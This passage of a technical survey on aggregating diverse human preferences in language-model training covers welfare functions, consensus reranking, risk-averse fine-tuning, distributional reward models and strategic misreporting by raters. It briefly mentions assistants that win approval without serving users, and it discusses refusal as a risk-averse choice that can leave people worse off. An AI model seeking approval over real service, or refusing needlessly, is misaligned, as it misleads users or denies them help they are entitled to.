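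This protects groups from policies that look good only because of guesswork. It also favours answers that already appear in the data, so it could prevent the assistant from giving a small group the unusual answer that group wants.

Their main result concerns how much data each welfare function needs. Let $n$ be the number of comparisons per group, $M$ the number of groups, $d$ the number of features that describe an answer, and $r$ the number of shared traits. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen policy's welfare falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

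$$C^*\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\Big)}.$$

This bound has the same form for the mean, the geometric mean and the minimum, so quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the possible shortfall under all three. The shared traits help when there are many groups. With 4,096 features, three traits and 1,000 groups, the first two terms in the brackets add up to about 316, whereas fitting every group separately would put 4,096 in their place.

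Protecting the worst off can still require extra data. The factor $C^*$ depends on how well the comparisons cover the answers that the best policy would give, and the best policy depends on the welfare function. If the worst-off group needs answers that raters seldom compared, $C^*$ will be high under the minimum. When groups supply different amounts of data, $n$ is the number of comparisons from the smallest group, so if one group supplies 100 and the others 10,000 each, the guarantee is the one for 100. This is probably too pessimistic for the mean, where errors about one small group matter little, but about right for the minimum. The bound is therefore compatible with Cousins's finding that high values of $\varepsilon$ depend more on sparse data.

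Zhong and colleagues tested the method in a simulation without a language model, using 24 groups in three clusters, each with different tastes. A single reward model trained on the pooled data fell well short on the geometric mean no matter how much data they added, even when every group had equal influence. Their method optimized only the geometric mean, but it also beat pooling on the average and the minimum. In this test, keeping track of who made each comparison therefore helped under all three welfare functions.

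The method is slow, and Zhong and colleagues leave scaling it to real assistants for future work. They say *Projection Optimization* (2025) offers a faster way to train for the same family of welfare functions, and that it handles several objectives as well as several groups.

### A direct test with people

An early experiment with language models and real people found that the choice of $\varepsilon$ made no reliable difference. In the DeepMind paper *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write statements that a small group could agree on. The study used 3,211 people in Britain, in groups of four or five. Each person wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the speed limit, and the model used the group's opinions to write 16 candidate statements.

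A reward model then predicted how much each person would agree with each candidate, given that person's written opinion. The Atkinson formula combined the predictions, and the group rated the winning statement on a seven-point scale. This method, called reranking, lets researchers change $\varepsilon$ without retraining the model.

On questions that divided the group, reranking by the average raised the share of statements that everyone at least somewhat agreed with to 40.8 percent, from 31.9 percent for the same model without reranking. It also raised the agreement of the strongest dissenter. The statements depended on what people had written, since agreement was about half a point lower when the researchers secretly left out a person's opinion.

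Bakker and colleagues then compared statements chosen by the average, the geometric mean and the minimum. If the choice of rule mattered, each rule's statements should have scored highest on that rule's own measure, but none did. The only difference larger than expected by chance was in the opposite direction: statements chosen by the average scored higher on the minimum than those chosen by the minimum.

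Bakker and colleagues suggest that the three rules had similar effects because maximising the average already helped the dissenters. The experiment supports this, since the prompt asked for the consensus view of a citizens' jury, so all 16 candidates were already attempts at compromise. Also, on about half the questions, everyone in the group started on the same side.

Prediction error might explain why the minimum did worse on its own measure. The minimum depends on one person's predicted agreement, while the average of four predictions has half the random error of a single prediction if the errors are independent. When candidates differ mainly in how good they are for everybody, the average can predict even the least satisfied person's view better than the minimum does.

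The reward model may also have been a problem. It learned from pairs of statements rated by the same person, so its training did not ensure that different people's scores were comparable. Using the minimum score may therefore have protected someone other than the worst-off person.

Bakker and colleagues say they assumed comparability for simplicity. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) calls the assumption questionable and notes that the experiment's successor, the Habermas Machine, instead uses a voting rule to combine predicted rankings. Another option is to collect richer data. Halpern and colleagues point out that how long a rater takes to choose can indicate how strong a preference is.

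### When the choice should matter

The null result is good evidence about choosing between 16 compromises but weak evidence about training, which can move an assistant much further in one group's favour. The value of $\varepsilon$ can matter only if the options force a trade-off between people, so that different values pick different winners, as with assistants A and B. The difference must also be large enough to detect despite the errors in the reward models.

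A developer can check the first condition with little effort by reranking the same candidates at several values of $\varepsilon$ and counting how often the winner changes. If it rarely changes, a study with human raters will show little difference, and the developer needs more varied candidates. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes one way to get them. While the model is still writing, the method searches for a statement that suits the least satisfied participant, so it can explore wordings that might not appear among a few finished drafts.

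Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) found a similar result when they compared rules in training. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, they trained Gemma-2B to predict how people in different countries answer survey questions. The training was federated, so each country's data stayed separate and the central server received only scores. The server combined these by taking the average, minimum or maximum, or by using adaptive weights that favour countries with low past scores.

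When the reward was cosine similarity, a measure of how closely a prediction matches a country's answers, the four rules gave almost the same results. On a separate measure of error, all four scored 0.05 on average and 0.06 for the worst country, even the maximum, which rewards the model for matching the country it already suits best.

The adaptive rule may rarely have been active in that test, because it used a plain average whenever a fairness index was at least 0.9, and the starting model already scored 0.97. The index is not very sensitive, since two groups with rewards of 0.9 and 0.6 still score 0.96. In *APPA*, the 2026 follow-up, Srewa and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.99 to keep the adaptive weights active for most of the training.

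The rules differed more when the model had to rank the possible answers and the reward was a score for correct positions:

| Rule | Average score | Worst country's score |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 |

As in the DeepMind experiment, the average did best for the worst off and the minimum did worst. The paper's text gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's worst-country score, the best of any rule, but its table lists 0.61 as that rule's average score. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that the survey data may make it relatively easy to satisfy all groups, and recommend tests with more conflicting preferences.

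### Choosing whom to ask

A developer can also use $\varepsilon$ before training to decide whose judgements to collect. Human labels are expensive, so developers often have a language model guess what a person would prefer, but the guesses are more accurate for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), which collects a limited number of human labels where they add most to welfare.

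Here a person's utility $U_i$ measures how accurately the training labels represent that person's preferences. It is 1 minus the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, and a comparison with a human label has no error. The method maximises

$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{(U_i + 0.5)^{1-\varepsilon}}{1-\varepsilon},$$

where $w_i$ is a fixed weight that lets the developer favour a chosen target group. (The paper writes $\rho$ for $1-\varepsilon$.) If each person has $m$ comparisons, asking person $i$ about comparison $j$ raises welfare by roughly

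$$\frac{e_{ij}}{m}\; w_i\,(U_i + 0.5)^{-\varepsilon}.$$

The term $e_{ij}$ is the expected error in the small model's guess, which WAPA estimates from the predictions of three larger models. If the small model gives an answer a 90 percent chance and the larger ones also give it 90 percent, the expected error is 0.09. If they give it 50 percent, the expected error is 0.41, so asking the question is much more useful. WAPA requests the label with the highest gain, updates that person's utility, and repeats until it has used up the budget. Ding and colleagues proved that this simple procedure finds the best possible set of questions, provided the estimates are right.

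They tested it on simulated people with written profiles, with enough budget to label 20 percent of comparisons. The target group was a random tenth of the population. These are the results for one of the four main datasets, as percentages of perfect accuracy:

| Labels | Everyone | Lowest tenth | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Chosen at random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
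| WAPA, ε = 0, equal weights | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| WAPA, ε = 6, double weight for target | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Asking better questions helped everyone, including the lowest tenth. Changing $\varepsilon$ did much less. With equal weights, raising it from 0 to 6 improved the lowest tenth by only 0.08 to 0.29 points across the four datasets. The effect is small because even at $\varepsilon = 6$, a person at 77 percent gets only about a quarter more weight than a person at 82 percent. Their utilities are close, and the offset of 0.5 makes the relative difference even smaller.

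The fixed weights had a much larger effect. At $\varepsilon = 0$, doubling the target group's weight raised its accuracy by 9 to 10 points and gave it more than a third of the budget, but lowered the average and the lowest tenth. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 6 as well restored 1.2 to 1.5 points to the lowest tenth and about half a point to the average, while the target group lost some of its gain. Helping a particular community can conflict with protecting whoever is worst served, so a developer who wants to do both needs both settings.

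Ding and colleagues then trained a model with DPO on the mixture of human and guessed labels. They compared its average accuracy with that of models trained only on guesses or only on true labels. With $\varepsilon = 6$, double weight for the target group and human labels for a fifth of the comparisons, WAPA closed 75 to 86 percent of the gap between those two baselines. The best rival method closed 50 to 59 percent. For the lowest tenth, WAPA closed 72 to 105 percent of the corresponding gap.

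The choice of welfare setting made very little difference by this stage. Ding and colleagues compared four settings on two datasets, and for people in the training data, no measure varied by more than 0.13 points between settings, while WAPA beat random selection by at least 0.37. The method is a good way to spend a labelling budget, but these experiments give little reason to prefer any particular $\varepsilon$.

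Label accuracy has the same drawbacks as training loss as a measure of satisfaction. For example, WAPA may use many labels on people who choose almost at random.

### Whether compromise can trap training

Every method so far uses a weighted sum of the groups' gradients. When one group's gain exactly offsets another's loss, the sum is zero and training stops. In *Beyond Compromise*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that training often stops too early, at what they call a risk-averse equilibrium. A much better policy may exist nearby, but one objective would have to get worse for a while to reach it.

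Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, temporarily ignores some objections. For each piece of text the model generates, let $A_k$ be its advantage for objective $k$, meaning how much better it is than expected. Let $S_k$ be the weighted sum of the other objectives' advantages. If $A_k$ is negative while $S_k$ is zero or positive, the method multiplies the objection by

$$m_k = 2\,\sigma(-S_k/\tau).$$

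Suppose a response has an advantage of +1 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, with weights of one half each. The ordinary weighted sum is zero, so training makes the response neither more nor less likely. With $\tau = 1$, the negative advantage is multiplied by $m_k = 0.54$, the sum becomes 0.23, and training makes the response more likely. As the possible gains on the other objectives run out, $m_k$ returns to 1 and the negative advantage counts in full.

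Tan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of objectives. When they weighted helpfulness and harmlessness equally, another language model gave their method an average score of 7.49 out of 10. The best competing method that also balanced the two objectives scored 7.03. It looks for updates that improve both at once. Removing the lenient step from Tan and colleagues' method lowered the rewards, so that step seems to help.

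The objectives here are qualities of an answer, and the method looks dangerous for minorities if they are groups of people instead. The size of the discount depends only on how much the others gain, however much the objector loses. Suppose the advantages are +1 for the majority and −10 for the minority, again with equal weights. The ordinary sum is −4.5, so training moves away from the response. With $\tau = 0.05$, the setting with the highest total score in the paper's tests, the discount removes almost all of the objection and the sum becomes +0.5. Tan and colleagues prove that the discount eventually fades, but acknowledge that in some conditions it could stay active for a long time.

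Traps arise because a real model's answers all depend on the same parameters, so changing one answer changes others. Compromise itself isn't the cause. If training could set the probability of every answer directly, each group's average utility would be a weighted sum of those probabilities. Every welfare function with $\varepsilon \geq 0$ would then have a single peak or plateau, and training could not get stuck below it. A developer who suspects a trap can train from several starting points and keep the policy with the highest welfare, without ignoring anyone's objections.

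## Penalising answers that some raters would strongly reject

Risk-averse methods lower an answer's score when some of its possible outcomes are bad, even if its average is high. This can protect minorities, depending on which outcomes the method counts.

### Four ways to score a spread

Suppose ten raters score two answers to the same question out of 10. A pointed answer gets 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 8, 8, 8, 2 and 1. A cautious answer gets 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 6, 6, 6, 6 and 5.

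| Measure | Pointed | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | **7.2** | 6.4 |
| 0.2 quantile | 2 | **6** |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 1.5 | **5.5** |
| Entropic value, γ = 0.5 | 4.4 | **6.3** |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 4.3 | **5.7** |

The 0.2 quantile is the lowest score that at least a fifth of the raters' scores do not exceed. It doesn't depend on how bad the scores below it are, so the pointed answer would still have a 2 if its lowest score fell from 1 to 0. CVaR over the worst fifth averages the lowest two of the ten scores. For scores $Z$ and a tail share $\alpha$,

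$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \mathbb{E}\big[Z \mid Z \le q_\alpha(Z)\big],$$

where $q_\alpha$ is the quantile. If several scores tie at the quantile, as the cautious answer's 6s do, only enough of them count to fill the share. The other eight raters have no effect on CVaR, as long as their scores stay out of the tail.

The entropic value counts everyone, but gives low scores more weight:

$$V_\gamma = -\frac{1}{\gamma}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\gamma Z}\big].$$

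This is the equally distributed equivalent of a Kolm-Pollak rule, applied to the scores of one answer. A larger $\gamma$ means more caution. In the example, the cautious answer scores higher than the pointed one once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.16.

Subtracting the standard deviation is the simplest penalty, but it can lower an answer's score when some raters like the answer more. If eight raters give an answer 6 and two give it 10, its mean is 6.8 and its standard deviation is 1.6, so it scores 5.2. An answer that all ten rate 6 scores 6.0 and ranks higher, although no rater prefers it. The other three penalties can't rank an answer lower because a rater likes it more.

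### Three tails

The formulas work for any set of numbers, and papers apply them to three different sets.

| Tail across | What varies | Effect of collecting more ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People | Which rater judges a given answer | The estimate improves, but the disagreement remains |
| Outputs | Which prompt arrives and which answer the model samples | The assistant can still produce bad answers |
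| Guesses | Which of the reward functions that fit the data is the true one | The tail shrinks |

The two raters who disliked the pointed answer are in a tail across people. A model that usually answers well but writes something abusive once in a thousand attempts has a tail across outputs. An answer unlike anything in the training data has a tail across guesses about its score, because the true score could be far below the estimate even if all raters agree about the answer. The pessimistic method of Zhong and colleagues in the previous section dealt with this last kind of tail.

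*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes between risk from the choice of competing answer and risk across raters, and notes that applying CVaR across raters' identities gives an objective closely related to group DRO. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) instead estimates confidence bounds for the learned reward, allowing for raters' different levels of expertise, and picks the candidate answer with the best lower bound. This protects against mistakes in the reward model, but it would still allow an answer that a tenth of people hate if its reward were estimated precisely.

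### Learning a spread of scores from comparisons

Distributional preference learning, the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, is meant to estimate the low scores some people would give an answer when nobody has recorded who made each comparison. The reward model gives each answer a distribution of scores, which takes one of two forms.

The first is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The model predicts that a rater will choose $a$ over $b$ if a score drawn from $a$'s curve is higher than one drawn from $b$'s. When the rater did choose $a$, the loss is

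$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below $t$. Suppose $a$'s mean is one point higher. With standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8, the model predicts that 84 percent of raters will choose $a$. With 2.4 and 3.2, it predicts 60 percent. Training can therefore account for inconsistent choices by widening the curves instead of pushing the means together.

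The second form is categorical. It gives each answer a probability $p_i$ for each of ten evenly spaced scores, and the loss is

$$-\log \sum_{i}\sum_{j} p_i(a)\,p_j(b)\,w_{ij},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is 1 if score $i$ is higher than score $j$, one half if they are equal and 0 if it is lower. This form can represent an answer that most people love and a few hate. A bell curve can't. Fitted to the pointed answer's mean and standard deviation, it would put about a sixth of raters above 10, the top of the scale. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that when several people rate the same answer, their disagreement is often clustered or polarised, which favours the more flexible form.

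Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data in which a hidden coin toss affected the utility of some options and not others. Both forms reported a wide spread where the coin toss mattered. They also defined a measure of how much disagreement a whole dataset contains:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2(a)]}.$$

The numerator measures how much average scores differ between answers, and the last term is the typical variance of the scores for a single answer. If these are 3 and 1, $r^2$ is 0.75, so differences between answers explain three quarters of the variation in scores and unrecorded factors explain the rest.

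A learned spread is still an interpretation of the data. An even split between two answers can mean that half the raters strongly prefer each one or that nobody cares. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies when disagreement reflects lasting differences between people and when forced choice has hidden a lack of preference. The two cases call for opposite treatment, because only in the first would anyone reject an answer. Differences between raters' zero points are also a problem, because the low end of a distribution across people has no clear meaning unless their levels are comparable.

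Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also object that the method learns a separate distribution for each answer and doesn't track which raters are at the bottom of it. Suppose a tenth of users hate each of ten answers. The distributions would be identical whether the same people hated all ten or a different tenth hated each one, although in the second case everyone would hate only one answer. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues think this matters for sequences of decisions but not for choosing a single chatbot answer. But a person who uses an assistant every day gets a sequence of answers, so for minorities the objection seems to apply to chatbots too.

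### The test on helpful and harmless answers

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Raters had picked the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half. The reward model's input did not indicate which criterion raters had used for each comparison.

At first the model could guess which half of the data a prompt came from, because most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data using the opposite instruction. GPT-3.5 agreed with the original rater 63 percent of the time when both used the same instruction.

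The $r^2$ measure detected the mixture. With bell curves, it was 0.89 on helpfulness data alone, 0.77 on harmlessness data alone and 0.53 on the combination. With the categorical form, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both forms show the same pattern, but their values differ a lot, so a developer shouldn't read 0.41 as proof that hidden factors explain 59 percent of real disagreement. Training for the categorical form also included a small bonus for spreading out the probabilities, which may explain part of the difference.

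The researchers then collected 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to trick assistants into causing harm. They counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer higher. They also counted how often it agreed with human raters about which of two answers to an ordinary prompt was more helpful. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues later ran the same test on their own method, which keeps a set of reward models, each fitting a different group of mutually compatible preferences.

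| Reward model, trained on combined data | Ranked by | Preferred the harmful answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve | 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical | 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |
| Set of reward models | Mean | 17.6% | 66.1% |
| Set of reward models | 0.1 quantile | 15.0% | 65.7% |

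Ranking by the 0.01 quantile of the categorical form reduced the number of mistakes from 47 pairs under standard training to 25. The improvement came entirely from using the quantile, since the same model did worse than standard training when ranked by its mean. The categorical form caused the two-point loss in helpfulness accuracy, which was 66.2 percent with both the mean and the quantile.

A harmful answer often looks very helpful under one instruction and terrible under the other. Its mean score can be high, but its distribution is wide, so its lower quantile is poor. A safe refusal has a narrower distribution and scores higher at that quantile.

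This is good evidence that the method can find a conflict nobody labelled. It is much weaker evidence about social minorities, because the hidden split was between two labelling instructions rather than groups of people. The two sides were equally large, and the researchers knew which objection should take priority on these prompts. A group that makes up 2 percent of raters would supply very few comparisons for learning the bottom of each distribution. The researchers also tested only the reward models and did not train an assistant with them.

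The method could help minorities when a majority's preference is mild and a minority has a lot at stake. In the college example, the answer without grant information is worth 6 to well-off students and 1 to low-income students, while the answer with it is worth 5 and 9. The worst fifth of scores averages 1 for the first answer and 5 for the second, so training with CVaR favours including the grant information, which pooled training leaves out. This assumes the reward model has learned the true spread of scores, which it can't learn from comparisons between those two answers alone.

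### Choosing among finished answers

A developer can also apply a risk penalty without retraining anything. In *DARC*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a model write several candidate answers to a prompt and pick one by its entropic value. (Their β is the $\gamma$ used here.) They call the gap between the mean and the entropic value the risk premium. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the premium is 2.8 for the pointed answer and 0.1 for the cautious one.

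The method has several versions. One picks the candidate with the highest entropic value. Another first rules out candidates whose risk premium is above a cap, unless that would rule out all of them, and a third subtracts a multiple of the premium. The version that did best with human raters picks the candidate with the smallest standard deviation among those whose entropic value is within a set tolerance of the highest.

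Zou and colleagues offer two justifications, which concern different tails. The first is that the entropic value equals

$$\min_{Q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{Q}[Z] + \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\Big\},$$

where $P$ is the actual distribution of raters' scores and $Q$ is any reweighting of it. Imagine an opponent who can give dissatisfied raters more weight but pays a price for moving away from the real mix. The entropic value is the average score after the opponent's best move, including that price. This concerns people, and the penalty remains however many raters the developer asks.

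The second justification is a lower bound on an answer's true average. If $n$ independent raters score each of $K$ candidates on a scale from $a$ to $b$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every candidate satisfies

$$\mu \;\ge\; \hat\mu - c\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(K/\delta)}{n}} - c\,(b-a)\,\frac{\log(K/\delta)}{n},$$

where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the observed mean and standard deviation and $c$ is a constant. Controversial answers have a larger $\hat\sigma$, so their averages are harder to pin down. This concerns guesses. Four times as many raters halve the main penalty, and with enough of them the rule just picks the highest average, whatever the dissenters think. Zou and colleagues acknowledge the difference but use both arguments for penalising disagreement.

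An assistant in use can't ask a panel to rate each new answer. Zou and colleagues therefore reword each candidate several times without changing its style, and measure how much a reward model's score varies. This adds only 1.5 to 3.2 percent to the response time. The variation had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement, or 0.41 after allowing for average reward and length. Of the 100 prompts with the highest variation, 64 were also among the 100 on which people disagreed most. The measure is useful for finding prompts that need human attention, but a score that changes with the wording is different from a person's objection, and the guarantees for human ratings carry over only as far as the variation tracks those ratings.

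In the test with people, one set of raters supplied the scores for choosing answers and another set judged the chosen answers:

| Rule for choosing | Average rating | Standard deviation between raters | Average for worst 10% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | 7.56 | 0.67 | 6.73 |
| Highest entropic value | 7.84 | 0.60 | 7.36 |
| Lowest disagreement among near-ties | 8.08 | 0.55 | 7.62 |

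The near-tie rule beat picking the highest mean by 0.1 points on the 20% of prompts where people disagreed least and by 1.0 points on the 20% where they disagreed most. In the latter group, it won on 51 prompts, tied on 45 and lost on 4.

The cautious rules had higher averages than the rule that picks the answer with the highest estimated average. That couldn't happen if the estimates were accurate, so the highest-mean rule must have been choosing answers whose scores were too high by luck. The penalty seems to have helped by avoiding such answers, and so protecting against the worst errors in the estimates. This shows that caution can improve quality when estimates are noisy, but not that the majority gave anything up for the dissenters.

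The last column doesn't measure protection for dissenters either, because it covers the worst tenth of prompts, not the least satisfied raters. An answer that eight people love and two hate can have a high average and so stay out of that tenth. The lower standard deviation is more relevant, but a standard deviation also falls when fewer people are delighted.

### When the tail is over outputs

Risk-averse RLHF changes training instead of the final choice. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2024) want a model to behave well on the prompts most likely to provoke toxic text. At each step, the model writes a batch of outputs, one fixed reward model scores them, and training uses only the lowest-scoring ones. With a tail share of 0.2, it would use the worst 20 of 100 outputs.

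Training only on the model's worst outputs from the start would fail, because the model would have little chance to learn what a good output looks like. The method therefore starts with a model already trained on good examples, uses whole batches for a while, and then gradually shrinks the share of worst outputs selected from each batch.

One task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative openings, GPT-2's average sentiment score was −2.61 before training, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after the risk-averse version. Results varied considerably between the three training runs. The larger GPT-J improved from −1.51 with ordinary RLHF to −1.11 with the risk-averse version, in a single run. The method also reduced toxicity on the hardest prompts in two other datasets. However, it made the language slightly less natural. GPT-2's perplexity, which measures how poorly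 a model predicts real text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4. A smaller tail share raised both the reward and the perplexity further.

A developer has to choose the tail share before training with this method. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model that takes the share $\alpha$ as an input, so an operator can ask for more caution in medical advice than in creative writing. Training maximises

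$$\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G(x,Y;\alpha)\big)\big],$$

where $Y$ is an answer sampled for prompt $x$ and $G$ is its reward minus the usual KL penalty. To avoid sorting small batches, they use another formula for CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta - Z,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

For the pointed answer with $\alpha = 0.2$, the best threshold is $\eta = 2$. The average shortfall below 2 is 0.1, which gives $2 - 0.1/0.2 = 1.5$, as before. A small network learns the threshold for each prompt and risk level while the main model learns to write better answers.

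Liu and colleagues trained an adjustable version of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model at five values of $\alpha$ and tested it at four values in between. On a safety test at $\alpha = 0.2$, it scored 8.54, compared with 8.58 for a model trained specifically for that value and 5.57 for one trained at $\alpha = 0.9$. The adjustable model needed about 1 percent more parameters. Liu and colleagues used automated scoring instead of human raters throughout, and they offer no rule for choosing $\alpha$. They recommend that operators in high-stakes fields restrict $\alpha$ to a tested range, since anyone able to raise it can make the model less careful.

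In both methods, the worst tenth refers to outputs, not users. Chaudhary and colleagues take it from a batch of answers to different prompts, while Liu and colleagues take it from several answers to the same prompt. Neither method accounts for how raters disagree about a given answer, because a single reward model has already merged their views.

Suppose a reward model reproduces the raters' averages and scores the pointed answer 7.2 and the cautious one 6.4. If a batch contained both and training kept only the lower-scoring half, training would treat the cautious answer as the failure, and the two raters who hated the pointed answer would get no protection. These methods help a minority only when the reward model also gives low scores to the answers the minority objects to, as it might for a slur that nearly everyone condemns. To protect people, a developer has to apply the risk measure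 to raters or groups before merging their scores.

### What caution costs

The most obvious drawback is that answers become bland. Eight of the ten raters gave the pointed answer an 8 or 9, and none gave the cautious answer more than 7. If the assistant chooses the cautious kind of answer in every conversation, most users get noticeably duller answers. Liu and colleagues accept that strong risk aversion can needlessly make answers less helpful and less varied in casual or creative use.

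Refusals are a more extreme case. Suppose the assistant could also refuse to answer, and all ten raters would give the refusal a 4. Under CVaR over the worst fifth, the refusal scores higher than the pointed answer, by 4 to 1.5, although it leaves eight people much worse off. Under the entropic value with $\gamma = 0.5$, the pointed answer still scores higher, by 4.4 to 4, but the refusal overtakes it when $\gamma$ is above about 0.6. A refusal looks this safe only if the ratings leave out people it harms, such as someone who needed the information urgently. Evaluations that measure only toxicity or harmfulness would miss what people lose when the assistant refuses.

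Some answers are contested but right. If a tenth of raters strongly reject the evidence that a vaccine is safe, a vague answer's lowest ratings will be better than an accurate one's. Some users may badly need frank advice about sexual health that others find offensive. A risk penalty gives objectors a partial veto whether they belong to a minority or the majority, so it can suppress answers that a minority depends on. It also counts an objection to being corrected the same as an objection to being insulted. Answers should therefore be checked separately for accuracy, and the penalty should apply only to those that pass.

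Too much pessimism can also damage the reward model. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) trained reward models to withstand unfavourable shifts in the data, up to a chosen distance. On a standard benchmark, average accuracy was 72.3 percent with ordinary training and 72.9 percent with a distance of 0.2, a difference within the margin of error. Accuracy fell to 61.0 percent at 0.4 and to 46.4 percent, no better than guessing, at the maximum of 1.

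A developer can limit these drawbacks by deciding in advance how much average satisfaction to give up. For instance, the assistant could consider only answers whose estimated average is within half a point of the highest, and choose the one with the best CVaR across raters. In the example above, it would keep the pointed answer, because the cautious one is 0.8 points behind. With a tolerance of one point, it would switch to the cautious answer, but it would never choose the refusal.

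## How each rule can be gamed

A fair formula still gives a bad result if the utilities fed into it are false. Raters may misreport what they want, and outsiders may create accounts to submit false feedback or pose as members of a neglected group. Training may also produce an assistant that wins people's approval without serving them. The rules differ greatly in how well they withstand dishonest raters, but none can detect when a pleased user has been misled.

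### How one percent can take over

Suppose raters score two answers, A and D. For 99 percent of them, A is worth 8 and D is worth 1. The other 1 percent report 0.1 for A and 10 for D. The table shows each answer's equally distributed equivalent and the share of raters who would have to report the same scores as this 1 percent for D to win.

| Rule | A | D | Winner | Share needed for D to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
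| Mean (ε = 0) | 7.92 | 1.09 | A | 41% |
| ε = 1 | 7.66 | 1.02 | A | 31% |
| ε = 2 | 4.47 | 1.01 | A | 8% |
| ε = 3 | 0.992 | 1.005 | D | 0.97% |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 1 | D | One rater |

At ε = 3, a small gain to someone with a utility of 0.1 counts 512,000 times as much as the same gain to someone at 8. The rule therefore picks D, which leaves 99 percent of raters with a utility of 1. If the 1 percent report 0.01 for A instead of 0.1, D also wins at ε = 2, and if they report zero, D wins even at ε = 1. The mean barely changes in either case.

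These reports may be lies or they may be true. Medical advice, for example, can suit almost everyone but be dangerous for people with a rare illness. A high ε then protects those people, as intended. The numbers are the same whether the reports are true or false, so a rule that uses only the numbers can't protect a real minority more strongly without also becoming easier for a false one to exploit.

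The conflict is mild when the real minority is large. In the earlier comparison of three assistants, an ε of about 0.76 was enough to rule out the one that neglected a 20 percent minority. Even at ε = 1, dishonest raters would still have to make up 31 percent of all raters to get D chosen. When the minority was only 10 percent, ruling out that assistant required an ε of about 1.6, at which 16 percent of raters could get D chosen. The smaller the group a developer wants to protect with ε alone, the fewer dishonest raters it takes to exploit that protection.

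### Lying with comparisons

Raters who compare answers instead of scoring them can also gain by lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, notes that this follows from standard training's use of Borda count, which ranks answers by their average win rate against the others. Suppose three of five raters rank three answers in the order $a$, $b$, $c$, and the other two rank them $b$, $a$, $c$. Then $a$ wins 80 percent of its comparisons and $b$ wins 70 percent. If the two raters who prefer $b$ falsely rank $a$ last, $a$ drops to 60 percent and $b$ comes first with its 70 percent unchanged.

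The newer methods have the same weakness. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor the pessimistic method of Zhong and colleagues is strategyproof. Its example for MaxMin-RLHF needs only two raters and two answers. Each answer has two features, say detail and warmth. One rater cares only about detail, and the other cares equally about both.

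| | Balanced answer | Detailed, cold answer |
|---|---|---|
| First rater, honest | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second rater, honest | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| First rater, pretending to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |

When the raters are honest, the balanced answer has a higher minimum (0.5) than the detailed answer (0.375). If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth, the balanced answer's minimum drops to 0 and the detailed answer wins. The rater gains 0.25 by posing as the person the balanced answer serves worst.

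A single rater can do far more harm when the pessimistic method maximises total utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, in the worst case, one liar can reduce total utility from nearly the highest possible value to nearly zero by claiming to care intensely about a feature that nobody actually cares about and that only a bad answer has. This depends on the extreme assumption that the other raters' preferences combined are only as strong as the strongest preference one rater may report. If everyone's preferences were equally strong, one liar among 100 raters could not outweigh the other 99 in this way. The result therefore mainly supports limiting how strong a preference the system accepts from one person.

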